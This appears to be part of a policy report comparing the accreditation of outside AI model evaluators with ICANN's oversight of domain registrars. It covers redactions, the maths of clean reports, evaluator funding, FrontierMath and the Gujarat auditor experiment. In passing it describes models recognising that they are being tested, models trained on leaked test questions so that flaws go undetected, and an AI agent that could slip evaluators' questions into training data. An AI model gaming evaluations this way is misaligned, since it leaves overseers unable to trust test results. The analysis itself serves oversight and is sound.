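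### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The argument deserves some weight. If METR is right that AI research is speeding up, then publishing a list of which methods worked at Anthropic might speed it up elsewhere, which few people worried about the pace would want. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

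Neither motive explains keeping the evidence from readers who don't build AI models. Liam Byrne, chair of a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined for the same reason. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he replied that this was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse a parliamentary committee a confidential copy, and he asked for one by 11 December.

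Byrne's logic seems right, but a committee of politicians and their staff can leak, and Anthropic may reasonably worry about that. A small panel of technical reviewers who work for none of the developers might be safer. They would read the unredacted report and publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026) did something close to this in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted version and published a synopsis of the redactions with its assessment. In the November case, METR produced the findings itself, so a second group would have to check them.

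NSI's escrow arrangement suggests a further safeguard. Its escrow agent could use the data only to verify that the deposit was complete and properly formatted, and had to hold it until events specified in the contract occurred. A developer could likewise deposit the evidence behind each redaction, with a set release date. Measurements of how one company trained its models in 2026 will be much less useful to competitors in 2028, and researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

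### How much a clean report tells the reader

The developer's advantage also affects how much a reader should trust a favourable test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw before testing, and that the evaluator's tests raise a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. How much to trust a favourable result then depends on the share of flawed models that the tests catch, which readers rarely know.

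Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have a serious flaw and 800 would be sound. The tests wrongly flag 40 of the sound models, and the other 760 get clean reports. If the tests catch 90 percent of the flawed models, they miss 20, so 780 models get clean reports and 20 of those are flawed. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is then 20 ÷ 780, or about 2.6 percent. If the tests catch only half of the flawed models, they miss 100, and the chance rises to 100 ÷ 860, or about 11.6 percent.

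| Share of flawed models the tests catch | Flawed models with a clean report | Sound models with a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| 5% | 190 | 760 | 20% |

In the last row, the tests flag flawed models no more often than sound ones, so the clean report leaves the chance at 20 percent.

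Weak tests undermine a failing result much less than a passing one. Tests that catch 90 percent of flawed models flag 220 models, of which 180, or 82 percent, are flawed. Tests that catch 50 percent flag 140, of which 100, or 71 percent, are flawed. A mediocre evaluator's warnings are therefore still well worth acting on, but its approvals, which developers are most likely to quote, are worth little.

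A second clean report helps only if the second evaluator can find flaws that the first one missed. Suppose two evaluators each independently catch half of the flawed models. Together they miss 50 of the 200 flawed models, while 722 of the sound models pass both evaluations. The chance of a flaw after two clean reports is 50 ÷ 772, or about 6.5 percent. If every evaluator has the same blind spots and makes the same false alarms, the chance stays at 11.6 percent however many clean reports the developer collects. The reports would be even harder to interpret if the developer could choose which ones to publish.

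The catch rate depends on facts that the developer knows better than anyone. Its staff know whether they changed the model after the evaluator tested it, whether the training data contained similar tests, and whether the in-house team has found kinds of flaws that the evaluator wasn't looking for. Models can also recognise some tests. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Two evaluators could therefore both write "we found no serious flaws" when one report justified an estimate of 2.6 percent and the other 11.6 percent.

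An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing, alongside its result, the share of planted flaws it catches in test models. This would reveal almost nothing about how the developer trains its models, so the reasons Anthropic gave for its November redactions wouldn't apply. That share would probably be somewhat too high, because planted flaws tend to resemble the flaws people already know to look for.

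### Keeping the evaluator's tests from the training staff

An information barrier is still useful in AI evaluation, between the outside evaluator's private tests and the staff who train the model. If the training staff have the test questions, they can train the model to pass them without removing the flaw. This can also happen by accident if test questions end up in the training data. In the example, a leak that cut the catch rate from 90 percent to 50 percent would raise the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 2.6 percent to 11.6 percent, and the report would look the same.

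This barrier is hard to maintain because most developers won't let a copy of the model leave their systems, so an evaluator's questions usually have to pass through the developer's computers, which may record them. The problem is worse for embedded evaluators, who may write the tests on the developer's hardware. The developer would need to store these records separately, keep the training staff away from them, and delete them after an agreed time.

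NSI's methods fit here better than anywhere else in the comparison, because the aim is again to stop information from moving between two parts of one company. The engineers who run the evaluator's tests could be separate from those who train the model. Both groups could sign certificates, and an independent auditor could check each year who had opened the records.

The evaluator can also test the barrier by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. If a model answers 95 percent of the old questions correctly but only 70 percent of the new ones, the most likely explanation is that the old ones have leaked. Register.com had no similar way to tell whether NSI's retail arm was seeing the registry's records.

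A complete barrier would hinder repairs, though, because the developer needs examples of a flaw to fix it. The evaluator could disclose half of the tests that a model fails. Suppose a model fails 40 private tests, the evaluator gives the developer 20 of them, and the developer retrains the model. If the new version passes all 20 disclosed tests but still fails 15 of the others, the developer has mostly taught the model to pass particular tests. If it fails only one or two of the others, the repair has probably worked. The evaluator should then retire the 20 disclosed tests and write replacements.

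The barrier also has to cover AI agents. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, which suggests that AI systems now do much of the work of improving models. An agent that prepares training data and can search the company's files might find an evaluator's questions and add them to the data without any employee noticing. Staff training certificates wouldn't prevent this. The developer would have to deny agents access to the files containing the questions, and the auditor would have to check the agents' permissions as well as the employees'.

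## Accrediting registrars and accrediting evaluators

A yearly audit of an information barrier is only as good as the auditor, so someone has to decide which firms are fit to do it. ICANN made a similar decision about registrars in 1999, mostly by reading their applications.

### How a company became a registrar in 1999

ICANN's *Statement of Registrar Accreditation Policy* (1999) set an application fee of $2,500 for companies that wanted to join the test phase and $1,000 for everyone else. ICANN aimed to decide within thirty days of receiving a complete application.

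Applicants had to show ten capabilities. Most were ordinary for a business, such as a secure connection to the registry, daily backups and enough staff (five full-time employees was sufficient). A registrar also had to let customers leave without interrupting service to their domain names, and to make sure the names kept working if it went out of business.

The policy treated $500,000 of liability insurance and $70,000 of ready capital as sufficient, and ICANN would accept less from an applicant that could justify it. Patience reported that the draft had set the capital figure at $100,000. NSI objected to the draft rules as "stifling market innovation through regulation", according to Internet News' *Network Solutions Weighs In On ICANN Guidelines*.

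ICANN could refuse an applicant that had made misleading statements. It could also refuse one if a manager, or an owner of 5 percent or more, had a fraud judgment or a conviction for a financial offense from the past ten years.

A new company that didn't yet have the ten capabilities could still qualify if it had a reasonably detailed business plan that persuaded ICANN it could develop them in time. This was sensible in a market that had only ever had one seller, but it meant that ICANN accredited some companies based on their plans.

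NSI later ran the closest thing to a practical exam. *Registrar Competition* (McLaughlin, 1999), a memo from ICANN to applicants, listed fifteen steps from application to launch. Near the end, the registrar tested its software on NSI's test platform, and NSI verified that the software worked with the registry.

Most applicants probably did not find the entry test hard. ICANN judged all 31 applicants for the test phase qualified, although it had only five places, and it also approved the next three applications it processed.

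### What the contract let ICANN do

Each registrar then signed a five-year contract. The version ICANN posted in September 1999 required the registrar to keep records of its dealings with customers and let ICANN inspect them. It also required the registrar to deposit a copy of its customer database in escrow, so that someone else could look after the customers if the registrar failed. The contract left the schedule and format of these deposits to a separate ICANN policy.

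ICANN could end the contract on seven grounds:

- a misleading application
- a conviction or official discipline of the registrar for dishonesty
- a similar conviction of an officer or director whom the registrar did not remove
- a breach that the registrar failed to correct within fifteen working days
- disobeying a ruling that ordered it to comply
- continuing to endanger the stability of the internet after a warning
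- insolvency

ICANN had to give fifteen days' notice unless the registrar was insolvent, and a registrar that asked for arbitration could stay accredited while the arbitrators considered the case. ICANN could seek an order making the registrar comply, but could not fine it, because under the contract a registrar could owe ICANN only its unpaid fees. The contract also gave registrants no rights, so a customer who learned that her registrar had never made an escrow deposit could not use it to force the registrar to make one.

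### Domain tasting

A registrar that cancelled a new name within five days got the whole registry fee back. Some registrars used this to "taste" names by registering huge numbers of them, putting advertisements on them, and keeping only those that attracted enough visitors to repay the yearly fee. According to CircleID (2008), normal registrars took refunds on 1 or 2 percent of their registrations, while tasters took them on close to 100 percent.

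ICANN dealt with domain tasting by charging for it. From July 2008, a registrar paid 20 cents for each cancellation beyond a monthly allowance, which was 10 percent of the new names it kept or 50 names, whichever was greater. By April 2009, most registries had stopped giving refunds for cancellations above the allowance. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* reports the results.

| Month | Cost of each excess cancellation | Names cancelled in the grace period |
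|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Nothing | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 |

A charge of 20 cents per cancelled name reduced cancellations by 84 percent in a month. For a taster that kept one name in a hundred, the charge on the 99 rejects added about $20 to the cost of the name it kept, ignoring the allowance. The later rule added about $668, which few names could earn from advertisements.

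Registrars engaged in domain tasting could meet every requirement for accreditation. The 1999 contract obliged registrars to obey any ICANN policy against speculation in names, but that clause had no effect until ICANN adopted such a policy. The charge on cancellations worked quickly because the registry already counted every cancellation, so nobody had to investigate a registrar or prove its intent.

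### Front running

Many people suspected a worse practice, front running, in which a company sees a customer search for a name and registers it before the customer can. In its *Report on Domain Name Front Running* (2008), ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee examined 120 complaints and could not prove any of them. About 37 percent looked like tasting, and in another 25 percent someone else had wanted the same name. Coincidences were more likely than the complainants thought, since people and registrars checked .com and .net names about 2,000 times a second. But the committee added that it had not disproved front running either.

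Network Solutions, by then no longer owned by the registry, was openly doing something similar. From January 2008, if someone searched its site for an available name and didn't buy it, the company reserved the name for four days. Its spokeswoman said "we are just holding it", according to Pinsent Masons' *Network Solutions faces front running law suit*, but a customer who wanted the name during those four days had to buy it from Network Solutions. The hold fell within the refund period, so it presumably cost the company nothing.

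Customers sued, and Network Solutions settled for more than $1 million, a figure from Michael Palage's *Domain Name Registry-Registrar Vertical Separation* in CircleID. Palage disclosed that he advised a registry company that wanted to keep registrars out of the registry business, so he had a reason to emphasize registrars' misconduct.

ICANN commissioned the security researcher Benjamin Edelman to study secret front running. According to ICANN's *Results of Domain Name Front Running Study* (2009), he ran more than 600 tests over ten months and found no evidence of it. Sullivan (2009) replied in *ICANN study on domain front-running*, a post to a list for network engineers, that a name held for less than the refund period would probably never appear in the domain name system, so such tests could miss it. He thought the study did harm because "it looks like a result, but it isn't one", and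 because it made others less likely to fund a better one.

### RegisterFly

RegisterFly sold domain names as a reseller for other registrars and never passed ICANN's entry test. Around the end of 2004, ICANN accredited a company called Top Class Names, which changed its name to RegisterFly.com within a couple of months. ICANN later learned that the management had changed too. ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007) calls this "back-door accreditation", in which an unaccredited company buys an accredited one and takes over its role.

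By 2006 RegisterFly had roughly 100,000 customers and a million names, and it was failing to renew names that customers wanted to keep. ICANN met with RegisterFly's executives in June and December, and they promised to fix the problems. Then the owners fell out and went to court. ICANN sent two employees to copy the customer records, but RegisterFly refused to let them in.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. ICANN reported the loss of hundreds, possibly thousands, of names. CircleID estimated that at least 75,000 registrations were "lost" in January 2007 alone, though owners may have later recovered some of them.

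On 16 March 2007, ICANN gave notice that RegisterFly's accreditation would end on 31 March (ICANN, *Termination of RegisterFly.com Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, 2007). RegisterFly asked for arbitration. ICANN (2007) explained that it could not move the customers to another registrar while RegisterFly was still accredited, so it sued for breach of contract. In April it won an injunction ordering RegisterFly to hand over its customer data, and in May the court held RegisterFly in contempt for not obeying. On 29 May, nearly a year after ICANN first met with RegisterFly, GoDaddy agreed to take over the more than 850,000 names (ICANN, 2007).

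Escrow should have made most of this unnecessary, because ICANN would already have had a copy of the records. ICANN's 1999 policy had called for daily deposits. But ICANN didn't choose a preferred supplier until August 2007, when it picked Iron Mountain from seven bids (Pritz, 2007, *Information regarding Data Escrow*).

ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, called for a review of the whole accreditation process. One of the faults he named was that registrants had no independent way to compare registrars' performance (Levins, 2007, *Registrar Accreditation Agreement Process To be Reformed*).

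Accreditation at entry gave ICANN a signed contract with every registrar and, at least on paper, assurance of basic competence. Without the contract, ICANN could not have obtained the RegisterFly injunction. But passing the entry test was a poor predictor of how a registrar would behave three years later, or even who would own it. ICANN learned about misconduct mainly through customer complaints.

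### Who would accredit AI evaluators

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that go further than Connecticut's small pilot. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the registry sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

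Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will write the requirements for verifiers, decide who meets them and set procedures for suspending or removing them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives 2028 as the target for certification. Several other states have passed or proposed similar legislation.

| State | Who decides which verifiers qualify | What the law or bill asks for | Status |
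|---|---|---|---|
| California | Government Operations Agency | Checks of compliance with state law | Law; developers need not take part |
| Connecticut | A state department | Checks against safety standards set by the state | Voluntary pilot |
| Illinois | The act itself sets conditions | An audit by an independent, experienced auditor with access to all necessary materials | Law; audit compulsory |
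| Ohio | Attorney general | A plan from each applicant, with its staff, funding and independence policies | Bill |
| Minnesota | A state licensing scheme | Rules still to be written, with an advisory council | Bill |
| Virginia | Nobody yet | A study of whether to have a scheme | Law |

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Illinois act was the only US AI law that required an outside audit as of July 2026. A draft bill in Congress would license verifiers federally. The details for Ohio come from the bill as introduced in the Ohio Legislature, and those for Minnesota from LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026). Fathom (2026), a group that promotes such schemes, announced the Virginia study. Another proposal, California's Assure Act, would put outside auditors inside large developers, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major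 AI companies* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, so Britain has less need to accredit outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice lets developers choose their evaluators.

These schemes are much clearer about who accredits verifiers than about what verifiers should check. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission and had the state write safety standards. Amendments in August 2026 removed both, which BSA, a software trade group, welcomed. Under the amended bill, verifiers would mainly check compliance with state law, but a developer could fully comply with a law on publishing safety documents, for example, and still have a dangerous model. Ohio's bill would let each applicant propose its own procedures, so two licensed verifiers could apply different tests.

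Private standards fill part of the gap. An accreditor could already adopt AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, but it covers working conditions, which don't show whether an evaluator is good at finding flaws. Under the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor would at least have to state how much its work can rule out.

Liability has been the most contentious choice. As first written, SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. Immunity gives developers a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it also changes which certifier they would want.

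### Why competition could reward leniency

RegisterFly's customers knew something was wrong when their websites vanished. But if an evaluator misses a dangerous flaw, the developer's customers see a clean report and a product that works. They may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it only after someone has used the flaw to do harm.

This affects which evaluator a developer would choose. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a strict evaluator that caught 90 percent of the flawed ones flagged 220 models, and a lenient one that caught half flagged 140. Suppose both charge the same fee and each flag costs the developer $50 million in delay. The average delay cost per model is $11 million with the strict evaluator and $7 million with the lenient one, so the developer saves an average of $4 million per model by choosing the lenient one.

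The lenient evaluator also lets through 80 more flawed models per thousand. If each of those later costs the developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, the loss averages $4 million per model evaluated, which cancels the saving. In this example, the developer prefers the strict evaluator only if releasing a flawed model would cost it more than delaying one. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it, and the developer pays for it only if someone can make it pay. Civil immunity for certified models would therefore have pushed developers towards the most lenient certifier.

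Developers don't always behave this way. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in METR even though it publishes criticism. They presumably did so because praise from an evaluator known to be lenient would persuade nobody. That motive holds while sophisticated readers are the main audience for evaluations, but it would weaken if a certificate brought the same legal benefit whoever signed it.

Front running is the closest domain name parallel, because customers could not see what a registrar did with their searches. ICANN's methods also worked worst against it. Complaints proved nothing, and the study that followed may have been unable to detect the practice. AB 1405 as it stood in 2025 would have let the public report misconduct by AI auditors, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Such reports could expose an auditor that hides a conflict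 of interest, but the public would have little to report about one that tests badly.

An accreditor would have to test evaluators itself. It could give each applicant models containing 20 planted flaws and require it to find at least 15. An evaluator that catches 90 percent of such flaws would pass about 99 times in 100, while one that catches half would pass about twice in 100. Repeating the test each year with new flaws would show whether an evaluator had become worse at finding them since accreditation, which ICANN's entry test could not do for registrars.

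The RegisterFly case suggests further terms for accrediting evaluators. When an evaluator changes hands, its accreditation should lapse until the accreditor has examined the new owner. The accreditor needs penalties short of removal, and the power to suspend an evaluator while an appeal is pending. Evaluators should deposit their test records in escrow from the start, under a developer's security rules if necessary, so someone else can recheck the work if an evaluator collapses or loses its accreditation.

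### The case for waiting

BSA, a software industry group, called a state scheme for verifiers premature even after the amendments it had welcomed. The industry has an interest in avoiding oversight, but others have made the same point. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Illinois act requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees benefits in outside assessment, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

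ICANN's experience partly answers the point about the missing profession, since competing .com registrars didn't exist either until ICANN began accrediting them.

A registrar's job was fully specified, down to the ten commands it could send to the registry. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for testing whether a model will deceive its operators. If an accreditor makes today's tests official, evaluators may keep running them after models have learned to recognise them.

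Cost will also keep the number of evaluators small. ICANN thought $70,000 was enough capital to start a registrar. According to Stan, METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Few nonprofits or universities could pay for one such investigation.

Early licensing could also protect established evaluators. An evaluator gains experience of frontier models only if a developer gives it access, so a rule that requires experience, as the Illinois act does, gives developers some say over who can qualify. METR and Apollo would qualify easily, but a newcomer skilled at finding flaws might not if no developer had ever given it access.

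An exam with planted flaws would be fairer to newcomers because it measures what an evaluator can find rather than whom it has worked for. Accreditation could also be narrow at first, so that a biosecurity group could qualify to test for biological risks without showing it can audit a company's computer security. In the meantime, a public register listing evaluators and their owners, funders and past reports would exclude nobody and would give an accreditor information to start from.

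California's timetable allows this order of events, since the agency has until 2028 to certify its first verifiers. The hardest part of preparing will probably be obtaining realistic models with known flaws, because the developers own most of the models worth using.

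## Who pays the intermediary

An accreditor can check whether an evaluator is able to catch flaws. But even a capable evaluator may be lenient with the company that pays it, whereas registrars were paid by the public.

### Where a registration fee went

Suppose the baker bought a .com name from register.com in November 1999 and paid $50 for two years. Under the licence the Berkman Center researchers reviewed, register.com owed NSI's registry $18 of that. It kept the other $32 for its costs, its profit and its payments to ICANN. NSI could change its fee only if the change applied to every registrar, so it couldn't charge a registrar more for criticizing it.

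ICANN collected accreditation fees from registrars and up to $250,000 a year from NSI's registry. NSI also owed a fee for its registrar business, and Patience reported that it would pay $1 million of this in advance. Registrars had to keep paying during a dispute with ICANN, so they could not withhold fees in response to a decision they disliked.

Together, though, registrars had power over ICANN's budget, because the fees needed approval from registrars that paid two-thirds of the total. A registrar paying 70 percent could approve the fees alone, and one paying 40 percent could block them because the others paid only 60 percent. The Berkman Center researchers wrote that NSI would lose its veto once its share fell below two-thirds, but by this arithmetic it would keep the veto until its share fell to one-third.

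NSI had promised not to block fees that cost it $2 million a year or less. It had about half of all registrations in April 2001, so if fees were proportional to registrations, it could still have blocked any scheme that raised more than about $4 million a year from registrars. ICANN was supposed to supervise NSI's retail arm, and NSI could limit the money available for that supervision. Small registrars, by contrast, would rarely have enough votes to block a fee they couldn't afford, as the Berkman Center researchers noted.

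A body that accredits AI evaluators will face the same difficulty if evaluators or developers can vote on its budget. A fee fixed by law would avoid it.

### Keeping registry money out of the retail arm

NSI's retail arm also owed the registry the wholesale fee, but the profits of both businesses went to the same shareholders. From January 2000, NSI could have sold names to the public for $5, below the $6 that every rival paid the registry, and covered the loss with the registry's income, part of which came from those rivals' fees.

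The text of Amendment 19 that ICANN posted let NSI use its fee income "for any purpose in NSI's sole discretion", as long as NSI did not use registry revenue and assets to help its retail arm at rivals' expense. The Berkman Center researchers asked whether NSI could still use registry assets to promote businesses that did not compete with registrars, which the wording seems to allow.

Appendix 4 of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment 19 to Cooperative Agreement # NCR 92-18742* (1999) describes how NSI separated its registry's accounts from those of its retail arm. The registry became a profit-and-loss centre with its own accounting systems for recording its costs, revenue and cash flow. NSI had to maintain internal controls that an independent auditor could check. It combined the two sets of accounts only at company level, for tax and for reports to the securities regulator. NSI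 also moved the two businesses into separate buildings and restricted who could see the registry's monthly income and expenses.

Separate accounts would have exposed the $5 price, because the retail arm would have shown a loss on every name. They were less useful where the two businesses shared staff. The general counsel and several other senior officers worked for both businesses, and NSI divided their costs between the two. Suppose the legal department cost $1 million a year and did half its work for the retail arm, but NSI charged 80 percent of the cost to the registry. The retail arm would pay $200,000 for $500,000 worth of work, and the $300,000 subsidy would look like an ordinary division of shared costs.

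NSI paid the shared officers and its chief executive according to the whole company's results. This was better than paying them according to the retail arm's results alone, but it still rewarded them for taking customers from rivals. If a customer moved from register.com to NSI's retail arm, the registry still earned $6, and the company gained the $9 a year that the retail arm made on each name after paying the registry.

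An AI developer could give its in-house evaluation team a separate budget and still have the same problem. If the executive in charge of the team holds company shares, a delayed release costs that executive money even if the budgets are completely separate.

### How evaluators earn their living

AI companies often pay the outside assessors who evaluate their models. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models, and that some declined. It also said that no payment ever depended on the results. That condition removes the most direct financial pressure on assessors, but they may still feel pressure to please the company because they want to be hired again.

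OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors alongside that statement. An assessor needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Both the assessor's work and the contract terms were confidential, so an assessor also needed permission to tell readers what conditions it had accepted. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

The November 2026 agreements are better in this respect. Apollo Research describes its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its pilot. OpenAI now has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

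METR has one of the strictest funding policies among the evaluators. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* page adds that it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that the work is expensive because METR has to compete with AI companies for people who understand how those companies train their models.

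METR accepts many free tokens from AI companies and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Large investigations, such as its Hugging Face inquiry, use so many tokens that some work could become much harder to afford if a developer stopped providing them.

METR's donors may also have interests of their own. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The rule on METR's donation page covers companies' employees but does not mention their investors.

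By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says Apollo generally asks clients for the market rate. Apollo refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, and accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

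Apollo's published rules don't limit how much of its income can come from one developer. The international ethics code for accountants treats an audit firm as potentially too dependent when a single public-interest client supplies more than 15 percent of its fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers could hardly stay below that threshold, because even five developers paying equal amounts would each supply 20 percent.

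Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and workspace, and approves the staff Transluce sends. The two intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but if an evaluator's owners might one day sell to the developer, they have far more at stake than the evaluation fee.

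Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of the evaluators it has named, announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture's income from the partnership may be small for a firm of its size, but readers of its evaluation ought to know the amount.

Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has at the company.

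The last point is the hardest to answer. METR has said that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Yet in November METR publicly criticised how Anthropic had described the speed of its own research, which is hard to reconcile with Gyges's unqualified no. METR seems able to criticise Anthropic, but it can't make Anthropic keep working with it afterwards.

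### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer funding an evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024. It consisted of hundreds of unpublished problems that could take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent.

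Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The arrangement attracted little attention until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Besiroglu said Epoch should have pressed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

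Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. To test models independently, Epoch was setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10 percent. The earlier figure could still have been correct, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems. But outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from those differences, and OpenAI's access to the solutions gave them a reason to be suspicious.

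Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists OpenAI as the client for FrontierMath's development, and Epoch promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Other organizations funded some later work on the benchmark. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grantmaker, gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot that used unsolved problems.

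OpenAI has remained a client, however. Epoch lists two projects for it in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a system for checking answers to the unsolved problems. Epoch has mainly changed what it tells the public. Earlier disclosure would have prevented much of the trouble in 2025, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from seeing the solutions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant used to choose and pay its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment with paying auditors from a source other than the plants they audited. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

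The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

- Each plant got an auditor chosen at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

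Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once became more truthful only at the plants under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to take accurate readings.

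The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change its findings. It doesn't show how much each feature contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment might have done little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

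Back-checking would be harder for AI. Gujarat had numerical limits and standard instruments, so a large difference between two readings was a sign of error or dishonesty. With AI, two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model can deceive its operators. AI does have one advantage. A saved copy of a model stays the same, whereas a chimney's emissions vary from week to week, so a second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests on exactly the same model.

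But rerunning tests would catch only some of the ways an AI evaluator might be lenient. Gujarat's auditors wrote down false numbers, which back-checks can reveal. An AI evaluator could report every number truthfully and still help its client by accepting a narrow scope, softening its conclusions or leaving out an awkward test.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to clean up once the auditors became honest. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models, too few for a similar experiment. Most of these companies can legally ignore an evaluator's findings, so changing who pays might produce more honest reports without making the models any safer.

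### Showing only the clean report

Honest evaluators can still give the public a false impression if the developer decides which reports to release. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are flawed, and the tests catch half of the flawed models and wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound ones.

Suppose the developer hires three independent evaluators and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A flawed model gets no clean report only if all three evaluators catch the flaw, and the chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. So 175 of the 200 flawed models get at least one clean report. Almost every sound model does too, since the chance of three false alarms is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Of the roughly 975 models with a published clean report, 175 are flawed, or about 18 percent.

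The report has barely lowered the chance from 20 percent, but a reader who believed there was only one evaluator would still put it at 11.6 percent.

If the developer had to publish all three reports, they would be very informative.

| Reports that flag the model | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 686 | 3.5% |
| One | 75 | 108 | 41% |
| Two | 75 | 6 | 93% |
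| Three | 25 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

When the developer publishes only a clean report, the first three rows look the same to the reader.

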